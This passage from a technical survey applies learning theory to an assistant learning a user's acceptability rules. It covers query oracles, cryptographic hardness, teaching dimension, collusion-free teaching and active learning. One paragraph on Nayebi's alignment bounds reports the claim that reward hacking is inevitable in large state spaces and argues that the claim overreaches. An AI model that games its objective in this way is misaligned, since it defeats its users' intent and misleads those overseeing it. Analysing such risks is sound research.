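In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithm. Other public evidence suggests that the weaknesses do not involve factoring. Guidance from the US National Security Agency that week still accepted RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, but dropped some elliptic curves, which rest on a different problem. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University infers in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) says the Financial Times also reported that the research did not break RSA-2048. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that Cloudflare's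 chief executive advised people to assume that RSA is affected.

So the three assumptions probably survive, though the secrecy leaves some doubt. The DNF result is less doubtful because it needs only some one-way function, which any secure encryption or signature standard supplies. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the newer US post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Separate papers that Anthropic released on 30 November describe an attack on those standards, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would take a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the universe. NIST, which issued the standards, remains confident in them (NIST, 2026).

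A fast factoring method would remove this evidence that learning is hard, but it would not by itself provide a way to learn formulas or intersections of automata.

### How much computing power would be enough

Results from 1996 measure the gap between learning with few queries and learning in little time. The learner is given an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that solves any problem of a certain kind in one step. Unlike a teacher, the oracle has no information about the target. An NP oracle decides whether a puzzle has a solution when solutions are easy to check, for example whether any formula of a given size fits all the labels so far. Σ3, Σ4 and Σ5 oracles answer questions with three, four or five alternating layers of "there is" and "for every", and are presumably much more powerful.

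*Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) presents what Bshouty, Tamon and three colleagues proved. In every row of the table, the learner runs in polynomial time and asks polynomially many queries.

| Queries | What the learner can identify | Oracle if it may use random choices | Oracle if it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | DNF formulas and Boolean circuits | NP | Σ3 |
| Equivalence | Any class for which polynomially many short proposals are enough | Σ5 | Σ5 |
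| Membership | Any class for which polynomially many questions are enough | NP | Σ5 |

The Σ5 results also require that a computer can quickly check whether a rule is properly written and whether it accepts a given case. Under a similar condition, a Σ4 oracle is enough for learners that use both kinds of query and propose only members of the class.

The method in the first row is a version of majority vote that works without listing every hypothesis. The learner uses an NP oracle to draw random hypotheses that fit the counterexamples so far. The majority vote of a polynomial number of these hypotheses is close enough to the vote of all that fit, and is short enough to propose. For DNF formulas, the proposals are somewhat larger formulas with an extra layer, so Angluin's proof that equivalence queries alone fail does not apply.

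If P equalled NP, efficient programs could replace all these oracles. So a proof that one of these classes can be learned from few queries but only with long computation would also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done. This is why Angluin and Kharitonov had to rely on an unproven assumption.

A sufficiently capable teacher could replace the NP oracle. For example, a learner can test whether a complicated formula accepts every case by asking whether everything the formula rejects is acceptable (a subset query) and whether the formula accepts everything acceptable (a superset query). If both answers are "yes", the formula rejects nothing. The learner has then solved a logic problem that has nothing to do with the teacher's values. For a human teacher, answering these queries reliably would be as hard as solving the problem.

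### When the learner must check its own assumptions

Questions can save a lot of computing time if the learner knows how cases are distributed. Suppose a rule depends on only 10 of 1,000 features, and cases are uniformly random. A learner that asks questions can find the relevant features quickly by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the answer changes. A learner that only sees labels on random cases may have to search through about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten features. The three-condition rule belongs to a small version of this class, although the strike-out method makes that particular rule easy to learn from labels on random cases too.

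*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2026) gives the general rates. With membership queries, learning a rule that depends on k of n features takes time polynomial in n multiplied by 2^O(k). With random examples, the time grows like n to a power proportional to k, assuming it is hard to learn sparse parities with noise (rules about whether an odd number of a few features are true, with some labels wrong). Decision trees show a similar gap.

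These guarantees hold only if cases follow the assumed distribution. Testable learning, a model due to Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, adds a check. The learner may reject the data, but if it returns a hypothesis, the error must be within ε of the best in the class, whatever the distribution. If the distribution is as assumed, the learner must usually return a hypothesis. Lange and Qiao prove that if a learner can meet these requirements in time t with membership queries, another learner can get within ε of the best hypothesis under the assumed distribution from random examples alone, in time polynomial in t. So a learner that makes this check and asks questions can be at most polynomially faster than one that learns from examples without the check.

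The proof uses a procedure that runs the questioning learner without a teacher. The procedure starts with a batch of labelled cases whose labels either come from coin flips or follow a rule in the class. For each case, it flips a new coin and keeps the case only if the coin matches the label. It then runs the learner on the kept cases and answers all the learner's questions with coin flips.

If the original labels were coin flips, the kept cases still look uniform. The learner must then return a hypothesis, which does no better than chance on kept cases the learner has not seen. If the labels followed a rule, that rule fits every kept case, so the learner must either return an accurate hypothesis or reject the data. The learner's output therefore shows whether the original labels had any structure. An earlier theorem turns the ability to detect structure into the ability to learn, so the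 whole procedure learns without asking any real questions.

An assistant risks asking hypothetical questions about situations unlike those it will meet. The theorem concerns running time and applies when the teacher's labels may not fit the class. It does not apply to the 20-question method for the three-condition rule, which assumes that the rule is in the class and needs no assumption about how cases are distributed. Lange and Qiao leave open whether testable learning can be faster with questions than with examples alone.

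### Agreeing on many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) first counts only communication and ignores computing time. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives, each of which scores the possible states of a task between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state, exchange messages and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

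Nayebi's general lower bound is that, for some objectives and beliefs, any method of communication needs on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. With one person, one AI and a tolerance of 1%, log2(1/ε) is about 7, so a thousand objectives would take thousands of bits. That is a lot of questions but hardly impossible. The bound becomes prohibitive when M is enormous, for instance if every state needs its own objective.

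The communication required seems to grow more slowly with the number of agents, N, than the formula suggests. In the proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), each objective is a scaled sum of numbers that the agents hold privately, and the formula adds up the bits needed for each pair of agents. But one message can carry information for many pairs. The agents could pass a running total down a chain and send the result back, which takes 2(N − 1) messages of roughly log2(N/ε) bits each, so the total for this construction grows only slightly faster than N. The formula doesn't overstate the growth with the number of objectives, M, in this way, as long as information about one objective doesn't help with the others.

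The main question for human values is whether that condition holds. In the running example, verdicts on the 1,048,576 actions would take about a million bits to specify if they were unrelated, but 31.7 bits are enough because a rule connects them. Nayebi similarly concludes that designers should look for small sets of values that people can agree on.

A second bound adds a term that grows with the number of states, but only for agents that build shared beliefs by a particular method and revise them gradually. Nayebi also shows that agents who learn about each other by sampling can need a huge number of samples when their beliefs differ only about very rare states. Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting errors in its objective, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. This goes further than the theorem, which covers the worst case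 for one family of sampling methods. A user who knows which rare states are dangerous can point them out directly, and Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on those states.

The model makes communication easier than in real life because its agents are honest and reason perfectly. It also gives every agent the same scoring functions, so they can disagree about the state of the world but not about how good a state is. To represent an AI learning a person's values, the model would have to include those values in the unknown state.

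### Human values and the worst case

People learn a good deal about each other's values, and children pick up most of the norms around them from limited feedback. This is a serious reason not to apply the hardness results to human values. Shared norms had to be learnable by ordinary people, or they would not have been passed on, whereas cryptographic keys are not selected to be learnable. We cannot dismiss the cryptographic results on the grounds that worst cases are rare, because good encryption is hard to break for nearly every key.

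That argument shows less than it seems to. People begin with similar bodies, emotions and upbringings, so they may be searching a far smaller hypothesis class than an AI would. Training on human writing may give an AI some of this background, but how much is uncertain. People also infer each other's values well mainly in familiar situations, and often misjudge what even close friends would want in strange ones. And someone can apply their own values even if no one else can infer them, much as the holder of a key can decrypt messages that others can't. This is more plausible for personal values than for shared norms, since other people had to learn those norms.

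The theorems are therefore weak evidence that human values are infeasible to learn, but strong evidence that no efficient learner can find every set of values a small formula or network can represent, however many questions it asks.

Different feedback can sometimes remove the obstacle. In the example of the ten rules, if the user says which rules a sequence breaks, the assistant can learn each rule separately and efficiently with L*. The user must be able to tell the rules apart to do this. A teacher who takes on more of the work can also face computational limits, since even finding the smallest set of examples that teaches a rule can be hard.

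## Examples chosen by a helpful teacher: teaching sets since 1991

A user who knows their spending limit to the dollar can convey it with two purchases, one at the limit and one just above it. In 1991, Goldman and Kearns proposed a way to measure how much choosing examples this way reduces the number needed to convey other targets, and Shinohara and Miyano independently proposed much the same framework. In this framework, the teacher knows the target and the hypothesis class, and shows the learner the labelled examples that help most.

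A teaching set for a target is a set of labelled cases that the target fits and no other hypothesis in the class does. Some targets need larger sets than others. The teaching dimension of a class C is the number of cases that the hardest target needs:

TD(C) = max over targets c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c).

Given a teaching set, any learner that considers only consistent hypotheses will identify the target. When a learner identifies the target through membership queries, the queries and their answers must form a teaching set, since otherwise another hypothesis would also fit the answers. So the teaching dimension of a class is at most the number of membership queries needed to learn the class in the worst case.

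### Five cases for the three-condition rule

In the running example, five cases are enough:

| Case | Reversible | User agreed | Discloses private data | Other 17 features | Teacher's label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | all yes | acceptable | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | all no | acceptable | 8 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | all yes | unacceptable | 4 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | all yes | unacceptable | 2 |
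| 5 | yes | yes | yes | all yes | unacceptable | 1 |

Case 2 keeps the three relevant features of case 1 and reverses the other seventeen, so it eliminates every rule that requires a particular value for any of those seventeen. Cases 3 to 5 each change one relevant feature of case 1, and each refusal shows that the changed feature matters.

A learner that starts from one acceptable action and asks its own questions needs 20 more answers, one for each feature. The teacher needs only four more cases, because case 2 rules out seventeen features at once. The learner could not have asked about case 2 on purpose, since it did not know which three features to leave unchanged.

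No smaller set works. If the teacher shows only one acceptable case, a rule with an extra requirement that this case happens to meet will also fit. Two refusals cannot establish three conditions, because a rule made up of just one violated condition from each refused case fits everything the teacher has shown but has at most two conditions.

Goldman and Kearns prove that a rule with r conditions on n features needs min(r + 2, n + 1) cases. The teaching dimension of the whole twenty-feature class is therefore 21, one more than its VC dimension. Teaching saves so many cases here because the target rule is short.

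### How far teaching can differ from learning

The teaching dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension. Goldman and Kearns show this with the earlier class of VC dimension 1, in which either every action is acceptable or exactly one is forbidden. If an action is forbidden, the teacher only has to show that action, but if none is, the teacher must show all 1,048,576 actions to rule out every possible prohibition. In general, the class has a teaching dimension of |C| − 1, the largest possible, because each example in a minimal teaching set rules out at least one more rival.

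The hypothesis "everything is acceptable" causes all the difficulty. Without it, one example teaches any rule in the class. In every class whose teaching dimension is |C| − 1, removing the hardest hypothesis has the same effect. That hypothesis must be distinguished from |C| − 1 others and needs |C| − 1 examples, so each example must rule out exactly one of the others. Each of the others is therefore the only hypothesis that disagrees with the hardest one on a particular case. Once the hardest hypothesis is removed, each remaining hypothesis can be identified by its label for that case. More generally, if the teaching dimension is at least |C| − k, removing one hypothesis reduces it to k or less, whereas removing a hypothesis lowers the VC dimension by at most 1.

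A user who has no exceptions in mind can be much harder to learn from than a user who has one. People usually just say "there are no exceptions", but a small set of labelled cases cannot convey this to a learner that treats every exception as possible.

The teaching dimension can also be much smaller than the VC dimension. For example, a class can have 1,024 rules, each of which accepts one case that all the others reject. Ten more cases are labeled by each rule according to the binary digits of its own number. The rules produce every combination of labels on those ten cases, so the VC dimension is 10. Yet a teacher can teach any rule with one example, the case that only it accepts. The teaching dimension is therefore 1 while the VC dimension is log2|C|, the widest gap possible in this direction for a finite class. But the teacher has to know about that case, and a learner that sees random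 cases may wait a long time for it.

### Finding the best examples

Even a teacher who knows the target rule perfectly may find it hard to choose which examples to show. Each example eliminates some of the other candidate rules, and the teacher wants the smallest set of examples that together eliminate all of them. Goldman and Kearns prove that this task is equivalent to the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete, so no fast method solves it in general unless P equals NP. The problem stays hard even if no example is acceptable under more than three rules.

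A teacher can approximate the smallest teaching set by repeatedly choosing the case that rules out the most remaining rivals. The resulting set is larger than the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor, about 23 for a class of 3.5 billion rules. For the three-condition rule, this greedy method finds a smallest possible set, which has five cases. But to apply the method directly, the teacher has to count how many rivals each case rules out, which is impractical when the class is too large to list.

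Goldman and Kearns asked what happens when the rules have short descriptions. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, answered two of their open questions, and both answers were discouraging. First, computing the size of the smallest teaching set is NP-hard for rules that require a case to meet thresholds on both of two weighted scores, such as one for safety and one for usefulness. Second, Servedio proves that some modest-length monotone formulas, which combine features using only "and" and "or", need teaching sets of exponential size. A teacher who could write down such a formula would save an enormous number of examples.

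Knowing the form of the rule in advance can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Take the rule "the user has agreed and the action is reversible, or there is an emergency and a supervisor approves". If the learner knows that the rule has at most two alternatives and only requires features to be true, six examples are enough. Goldman and Kearns give the general bound as the total number of features mentioned plus the number of alternatives. They stress that the learner must know the number of alternatives beforehand. Examples can show that another alternative exists, but not that there are no more.

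### When the learner knows it is being taught

After cases 1 and 2 of the table, eight rules still fit. A learner that knows its teacher is helpful can choose among them without seeing a refusal. A helpful teacher would have varied every feature that does not matter, so the three that stayed the same must all matter. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) shows that two examples can teach any rule of this kind in this way, however many features there are. If the class also includes the rule that refuses every action, the ordinary teaching dimension for n features is 2^n, which is over a million in the running example, but a cooperative teacher and learner still need only two examples.

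The strike-out learner from earlier sections would also pick the three-condition rule after these two cases, because it always picks the most specific rule that fits the examples. But if a user happens to approve two random actions that meet the three conditions, eight or nine of the seventeen irrelevant features will match on average, and the learner will treat the matching values as requirements. The drop from five examples to two therefore depends on the teacher choosing the examples for this purpose and on the learner having that information. A learner that treats casual examples as deliberate ones will infer conditions the user never intended.

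In that case the mistake makes the assistant too cautious. In the class with at most one forbidden action, the same kind of reasoning is riskier. A helpful teacher would show the forbidden action if there were one, so a learner that sees an acceptable action can conclude that nothing is forbidden. This cuts the number of examples from over a million to one. However, a user who has a prohibition but didn't think of it might give the same example. A more cautious learner would assume that some action was forbidden until the examples proved otherwise, but then a teacher with no prohibition would again have to show every action.

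### Ruling out private codes

Once the learner is allowed to reason about the teacher's choices, it is hard to say what counts as cheating. The teacher and learner could number all the rules and cases, then use the fifth case to mean the fifth rule, whatever its label. Researchers call this collusion, or a coding trick. The number of examples would then no longer measure how hard a rule is to teach. Zilles and colleagues point out that collusion may also be impossible in practice, since a person and a machine may not represent the rules in the same way.

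Goldman and Mathias proposed the most widely used safeguard in 1996. It requires the learner to reach the target from the teacher's examples, even if someone adds more correctly labelled ones. The numbering code can fail this requirement, because a learner that received the fifth and ninth cases together might not know which rule the teacher meant.

Recursive teaching, also due to Zilles and colleagues, satisfies this condition. It arranges the rules in a sequence, and each rule's examples only have to distinguish it from the rules that come later. One way to build the sequence is to remove the rules that need the fewest examples, then repeat with those that remain. In the class with at most one forbidden action, the rules with a prohibition are removed first and need one example each. "Everything is acceptable" is then the only rule left, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension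 is the largest number of examples that any rule needs under the best possible sequence.

Preference-based teaching describes the same idea from the learner's side. The learner has a fixed ranking of the rules and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. Extra correct examples cannot mislead it, because they can only eliminate rules other than the target. For the three-condition rule, ranking more specific rules higher gives the two-example lesson. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues note in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* that preference-based and recursive teaching always need the same number of examples for finite classes.

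Non-clashing teaching drops the ranking and only forbids clashes. Two rules clash if each fits the other's examples. A learner given both sets of examples would have to name both rules at once, so any method that meets the Goldman–Mathias condition must avoid clashes. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) describes non-clashing teaching as optimal among methods that meet this condition and present all the examples together.

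These models need different numbers of examples for a small class of rules named after Manfred Warmuth. The class has ten rules about five cases arranged in a circle. Five rules each accept only two neighbouring cases, and the other five each accept two neighbouring cases plus the one opposite them. Any two labelled cases that fit one rule also fit at least one other, so ordinary and recursive teaching both need three examples. Non-clashing teaching needs only two. For instance, the teacher can teach "cases 1 and 2" by showing that both are acceptable, and "cases 1, 2 and 4" by showing that 2 and 4 are. The second rule also fits the first rule's examples, but the two do not clash because the first rule rejects case 4 and so does not fit the second rule's examples.

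These models still require the teacher and learner to share many assumptions. In the framework of Mansouri and colleagues, both know the hypothesis class and the learner's preferences, but a person teaching a neural network usually knows neither. Two examples are enough for the three-condition rule only if the user and the assistant agree on which features to vary and on what makes one rule more specific than another.

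### Recursive teaching and the VC dimension

Nobody has proved that recursive teaching never needs more labels than a fixed multiple of the VC dimension d. If that were true, every class learnable from a moderate number of random labels would also be teachable from a moderate number of chosen ones. *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes* (2016) gave the first bound that depends only on d, d·2^(d+1), and researchers later reduced it to a quadratic bound of about 39d². *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching* (Simon and Telle, May 2026) still listed the linear bound as a big open problem, and a Google paper from November 2026 still gave the quadratic bound as the known result.

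These bounds can be very loose. For d = 20, the first allows about 42 million examples and the quadratic one about 15,700, while the twenty-feature class in the running example needs only two. Warmuth's class has a VC dimension of 2 and a recursive teaching dimension of 3, so a linear bound would have to be at least 1.5 times the VC dimension.

The Google paper *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) solves a related problem. One person receives any number of labelled cases that fit a rule in the class, and may keep only a few of them, plus a short string of bits. A second person must use these to recover every label in the original sample. The previous bound that depended only on d was exponential in d. Cai and colleagues show that on the order of d² log² d cases are enough, together with about d log² d bits. An AI system running on Google's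 Gemini 4 Carbon found the result autonomously. The result does not settle the teaching question, because the cases kept must come from the given sample, whereas a teacher can use any case, and because the second person does not have to identify the target.

It is also open whether non-clashing teaching ever needs more than d examples. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, announced a proof that it does not, but their argument fails on Warmuth's class, where d is 2, because it needs a rule that two examples distinguish from all the others, and the class has none. In October 2026, Khazaliya and Kuske still called the question open. They proved that d examples are enough for one family of classes, in which each rule accepts a point in a network and its immediate neighbours, and the network can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples always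 suffice for these classes, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete if the class contains only some of the neighbourhoods.

The answer also depends on what counts as collusion. Simon and Telle report that some researchers now consider the Goldman–Mathias condition unnatural for certain applications. In one alternative, a form of subset teaching, the teacher repeatedly shortens each rule's set of examples, as long as no other rule's current set contains the shortened version. With different safeguards against coding tricks, this method never needs more examples than the VC dimension.

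### Responding to the learner's guesses

So far, the teacher has presented all the examples at once. A teacher can also watch what the learner believes and correct it, as in equivalence queries. Angluin's bounds for those queries assume the least helpful counterexamples. In *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*, Kumar, Chen and Singla asked how many fewer queries the learner would need if the teacher chose the most helpful ones.

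One of their test classes extends the spending-limit example. A case has d quantities, each on a scale from 1 to n, and the rule limits just one of them. The learner doesn't know which quantity matters or where the limit is, so there are d(n + 1) possible rules. The table gives the number of wrong guesses the learner makes before finding the rule, leaving out constant factors except in the last row.

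| Teacher's reply to a wrong guess | Learner that guesses any rule that fits | Learner designed for random counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| "No", without a counterexample | d(n + 1) | Not applicable |
| Least helpful counterexample | At least d(n + 1) | At least d log(n + 1) |
| Random counterexample | At most d log(n + 1) | At most log(d(n + 1)) |
| Most helpful counterexample | 2 | 2 |

With 20 quantities and a scale from 1 to 1,000, there are 20,020 possible rules, and two well-chosen counterexamples are enough to find the right one. Suppose the right rule limits the third quantity to 437. The teacher uses two cases. The acceptable case has the third quantity at 437 and all the others at 1,000, and the unacceptable case has the third quantity at 438 and all the others at 1. Only the right rule fits both, so a wrong guess fails on at least one of them, and the teacher replies with that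 case. If the learner's next guess fits that case but is still wrong, it fails on the other.

The same argument works for any teaching set. A wrong guess that fits the examples shown so far must fail on one of the remaining examples, so the teacher never needs more counterexamples than the set contains. The three-condition rule therefore needs at most five. The strike-out learner may need 18 counterexamples from an unhelpful teacher, but it needs only cases 1 and 2 from a helpful one. Choosing guesses cleverly helps a great deal when counterexamples are uninformative, but it makes no difference in the last row of the table.

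A teacher who sees the learner's guesses does not always need fewer examples. Kumar and colleagues show that, for certain families of learners, the number of best-case counterexamples equals the ordinary, recursive or non-clashing teaching dimension. Adapting to the learner can save more examples when its next guess depends on its current one, for example because it makes the smallest change that fits the new evidence. Mansouri and colleagues prove that if the learner's preference among rules also depends on which rules remain, some choice of preferences reduces the number of examples to at most a fixed multiple of the VC dimension. Researchers have not yet proved such a linear bound for recursive teaching.

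But that result relies on designing the learner's preferences to suit the class. In Warmuth's class, the method teaches each of the ten rules with a single example. Only ten labelled examples are possible, five cases with two labels each, and the method assigns a different one to each rule. This looks very much like a private code, even though it meets the condition that Mansouri and colleagues propose for step-by-step teaching. Under that condition, a learner with a uniquely preferred hypothesis must keep it as long as further examples fit. They acknowledge that collusion is poorly understood in this setting. The result is therefore weak evidence that a person could teach an ordinary learner so quickly.

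### How people choose examples

In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Faisal Khan, Xiaojin Zhu and Bilge Mutlu tested whether people choose examples as these theorems assume. They asked people to teach a robot which everyday objects it could grasp, by choosing objects and labelling them. The target was a cutoff on a single scale from hard to grasp to easy, so the best teaching set was the two objects nearest the cutoff, one on each side. None of the 31 participants in one condition used this strategy. About half began with objects at the two ends of the scale and moved towards the cutoff, and most of the others worked through the objects in order from one end.

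Starting at the extremes wastes examples if the learner already knows which scale matters. Approving a 5-dollar purchase and refusing a 990-dollar one leaves nearly every spending limit possible. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu suggest that starting at the extremes makes sense if the learner is also considering other features, such as size or colour. Two objects near the cutoff differ little in how easy they are to grasp, so their other differences could just as well explain the labels. Objects at opposite ends differ most clearly in the feature that matters. On this account, the teachers were trying to reduce the robot's errors after each example, whereas the teaching dimension is only the number of examples needed for certainty.

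Guidance can bring people's teaching closer to the optimum. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz had people teach a robot rules that required certain features, much like the three-condition rule. Without instructions, people fell short of the best strategy in several ways. When the researchers explained the strategy, people taught much faster, although they found some parts of it easier than others. In a 2014 paper, Cakmak and Thomaz found that this kind of guidance substantially improved teaching in three domains. An assistant could give similar advice, such as "show me another acceptable action that differs from this one in every way that doesn't matter to you".

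People who follow that advice must know which features matter to them. Participants in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiments knew because the researchers had told them the rule to teach. Users who could sort all twenty features into relevant and irrelevant would already know most of the three-condition rule and could probably write it down. The same problem arises when someone selects demonstrations to convey a reward function. Chosen examples are most useful when the teacher has a clear rule in mind but can't state it in a language the learner understands.

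Constructing the examples can reveal a forgotten condition. Suppose a user has only reversibility and consent in mind. To build case 2, they flip every other feature, including whether the action discloses private data. If they look carefully at the result, they may realise it is unacceptable and discover the third condition. If they label it acceptable without looking, the learner will permanently drop the privacy requirement, as the 20-question method does after a careless answer.

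Correcting a learner's guesses takes less foresight than preparing a full teaching set, but the teacher still has to know the rule to recognise the most helpful counterexample. A user who can judge individual cases but cannot say what makes them acceptable has to let the learner choose the cases.

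## Choosing which cases to label or compare: active learning since the 1990s

In active learning, the learner chooses which cases a person labels, but only from cases that occur naturally, such as a log of purchases or a list of planned actions. This avoids the senseless cases that membership queries can produce. Unlabelled cases are usually easy to get, so theorists mainly count the labels a learner needs.

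Binary search for a spending limit shows how much choosing cases can reduce the number of labels needed in the best case. Ten answers locate a limit between 0 and 1,000 dollars to within a dollar (0.1% of the range), while labeling random purchases takes about 3,000 labels to do so with 95% confidence. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published a general version of the method in 1994. Their algorithm, CAL, picks a random case on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, asks for its label, discards the hypotheses that contradict the label, and repeats. It skips any case on which they all agree, because the label could not rule any of them out.

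### When there may be one small exception

Many classes do not allow savings like this. Suppose a user lets an assistant phone at any time of day except during one unbroken period, and the assistant doesn't know whether there is such a period or when it is. If calls are equally likely at any time, a 15-minute period covers about 1% of cases. It could fill any of the day's 96 quarter-hours that the assistant has not asked about, so ruling it out takes 96 answers. In general, finding or ruling out a period that covers a fraction ε of the cases takes on the order of 1/ε labels, the same rate as labeling random cases.

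Only the search for a time when the user refuses calls takes many questions. If the user refuses a call at 2:00 but accepts calls at 1:45 and 2:15, eight more questions, four on each side, are enough to locate both ends of the refused period to the minute.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, use intervals like these to distinguish finding a good hypothesis from knowing that it is good. Suppose the learner assumes that nothing is forbidden until the user refuses a call. If nothing is forbidden, the learner is right before it asks anything. If a three-hour period is forbidden, random questions hit it after eight tries on average, and binary search then finds its start and end. For any given user, the number of labels needed to reach error ε therefore grows only with log(1/ε). But until the learner gets a refusal, it cannot tell whether anything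 is forbidden, so confirming that its error is below ε can take about 1/ε labels.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman prove that for any class with a finite VC dimension, some active learner needs a number of labels that grows more slowly than 1/ε, whatever the target. Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, shows how to convert any passive method into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, if the teacher makes no errors. The savings can take many questions to appear. If the forbidden period lasts one minute of the day, for example, finding the first refusal takes 1,440 random questions on average. A developer who wants evidence that an assistant is safe to deploy cares more about the number of labels needed for confirmation, which active learning may not reduce.

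### Two measures of what questions can save

The disagreement coefficient measures how widely the remaining uncertainty is spread. Take all the hypotheses that disagree with the target h on at most a fraction r of cases, and call this set B(h, r). Some cases will be in dispute, meaning that two hypotheses in the set label them differently. The coefficient compares the probability of a disputed case with r:

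θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(some two hypotheses in B(h, r) disagree on a random case) / r.

For a spending limit, θ is 2, because the limits in B(h, r) lie within r of the true one on either side and differ only on purchases in that range. If no calling time is forbidden, B(h, r) includes every forbidden period shorter than r, and together these periods cover the whole day. The ratio is then 1/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks. For a user with a 15-minute forbidden period, θ is 96.

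CAL needs at most about θd labels times a power of log(1/ε), where d is the VC dimension. Once every remaining hypothesis is within r of the target, the hypotheses disagree on at most a fraction θr of cases. The learner can halve r by reducing its error rate on those cases to about 1/(2θ), and log2(1/ε) halvings are enough to reach error ε.

In the running example, if the features are independent coin flips, θ is about 8 for the three-condition rule, which accepts one action in eight. For a rule with twenty conditions, θ is 524,288.

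The coefficient depends on the target and on how often each case occurs. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, introduced a measure that depends only on the class, called the star number, s. It is the size of the largest set of cases where some central hypothesis has a rival for each case that disagrees with it on that case and agrees with it on the rest of the set. Spending limits have a star number of 2. Intervals, such as a forbidden period, have an infinite one, but if the period must last at least 15 minutes, s is between 192 and 194.

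Hanneke and Yang prove that when the star number is finite, the number of labels needed grows only with log(1/ε) for any distribution, but when it is infinite, some distributions require on the order of 1/ε labels. They also show that the disagreement coefficient and almost all the other measures in the field equal the star number in the worst case over distributions.

The star number can be finite and still too large to help. For the class with at most one forbidden action, it is 1,048,576, with "everything is acceptable" at the centre. For the class of the three-condition rule, it is 1,048,575, where the central hypothesis accepts only one action and each rival accepts a different one. On the worst distributions, the number of labels must therefore keep growing in proportion to 1/ε until the allowed error, ε, falls to about one in a million.

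A learner can also need more labels if it may ask only about natural cases. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studies this effect for weighted rules with a cutoff. If a learner can invent cases, the number of labels it needs grows with log(1/ε) under every distribution. A learner restricted to a pool can nearly match this if cases of every kind occur and no boundary has a positive share of the cases exactly on it. If either condition fails, the learner may need on the order of 1/ε labels, even with unlimited unlabelled cases. Yes/no features violate the second condition. Even when both conditions hold, the learner may have to search an enormous pool to find the borderline cases it needs. Sharma proves that with three or more features, no pool size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that meets both conditions.

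### Wrong answers and missing features

A single wrong answer can ruin a binary search. Suppose the true limit is 437 dollars. The user correctly refuses a purchase of 500, then absent-mindedly refuses one of 250. Every later question is about a smaller amount, the user correctly accepts each one, and the learner settles on a limit just under 250. It will then wrongly refuse about 19% of purchases. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, point out that active learners tend to choose cases where such errors are likely, since the most informative cases are often the ones people label least reliably.

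A learner can correct independent errors by repeating its questions. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the learner can ask each of its ten questions seven times, for a total of 70 answers, and take the majority answer to each. The chance that any of the ten results is wrong is then below 3%. In general, random errors with probability β multiply the number of labels needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2β)², which is 1.6 for 10% errors and 100 for 45% errors. But a person who hears the same question seven times will probably repeat the first answer, so getting independent errors usually requires asking several people.

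Repeating a question doesn't help when the target lies outside the hypothesis class. Suppose the user allows up to 437 dollars for gifts and 250 for everything else, but the learner considers only a single limit for all purchases. The best single limit is 437 if most purchases between the two amounts are gifts, and 250 if most are not. Asking about the same purchase again gives the same answer, so the learner has to sample different purchases in that range. If 52% of them are gifts, it needs about 1,700 labels to identify the majority with 95% confidence. If 51% are gifts, it needs about four times as many.

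Choosing the cases still helps, because the learner can take all 1,700 from the disputed range. That range contains 19% of purchases, so random labelling would need about 9,000 labels. But the saving is no longer exponential. A learner that knew gifts might matter could find both limits with twenty questions.

Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved the first general limit of this kind and showed that a class without the target is enough to cause it, even if every label is correct. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened the bound. Let ν be the error of the best hypothesis in the class. For some distributions, any active learner that gets within ε of that error needs on the order of

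dν²/ε²

labels, for ε up to ν/2. In their construction, one very common case has an obvious label, and d − 1 rare cases have labels that are close to coin flips. Learning which way one of these coins leans takes about (ν/ε)² answers. A passive learner needs on the order of dν/ε² labels, because most of its random cases are the obvious one. With ν at 10% and ε at 1%, this comes to 100d labels for the active learner and 1,000d for the passive one, leaving out constant factors.

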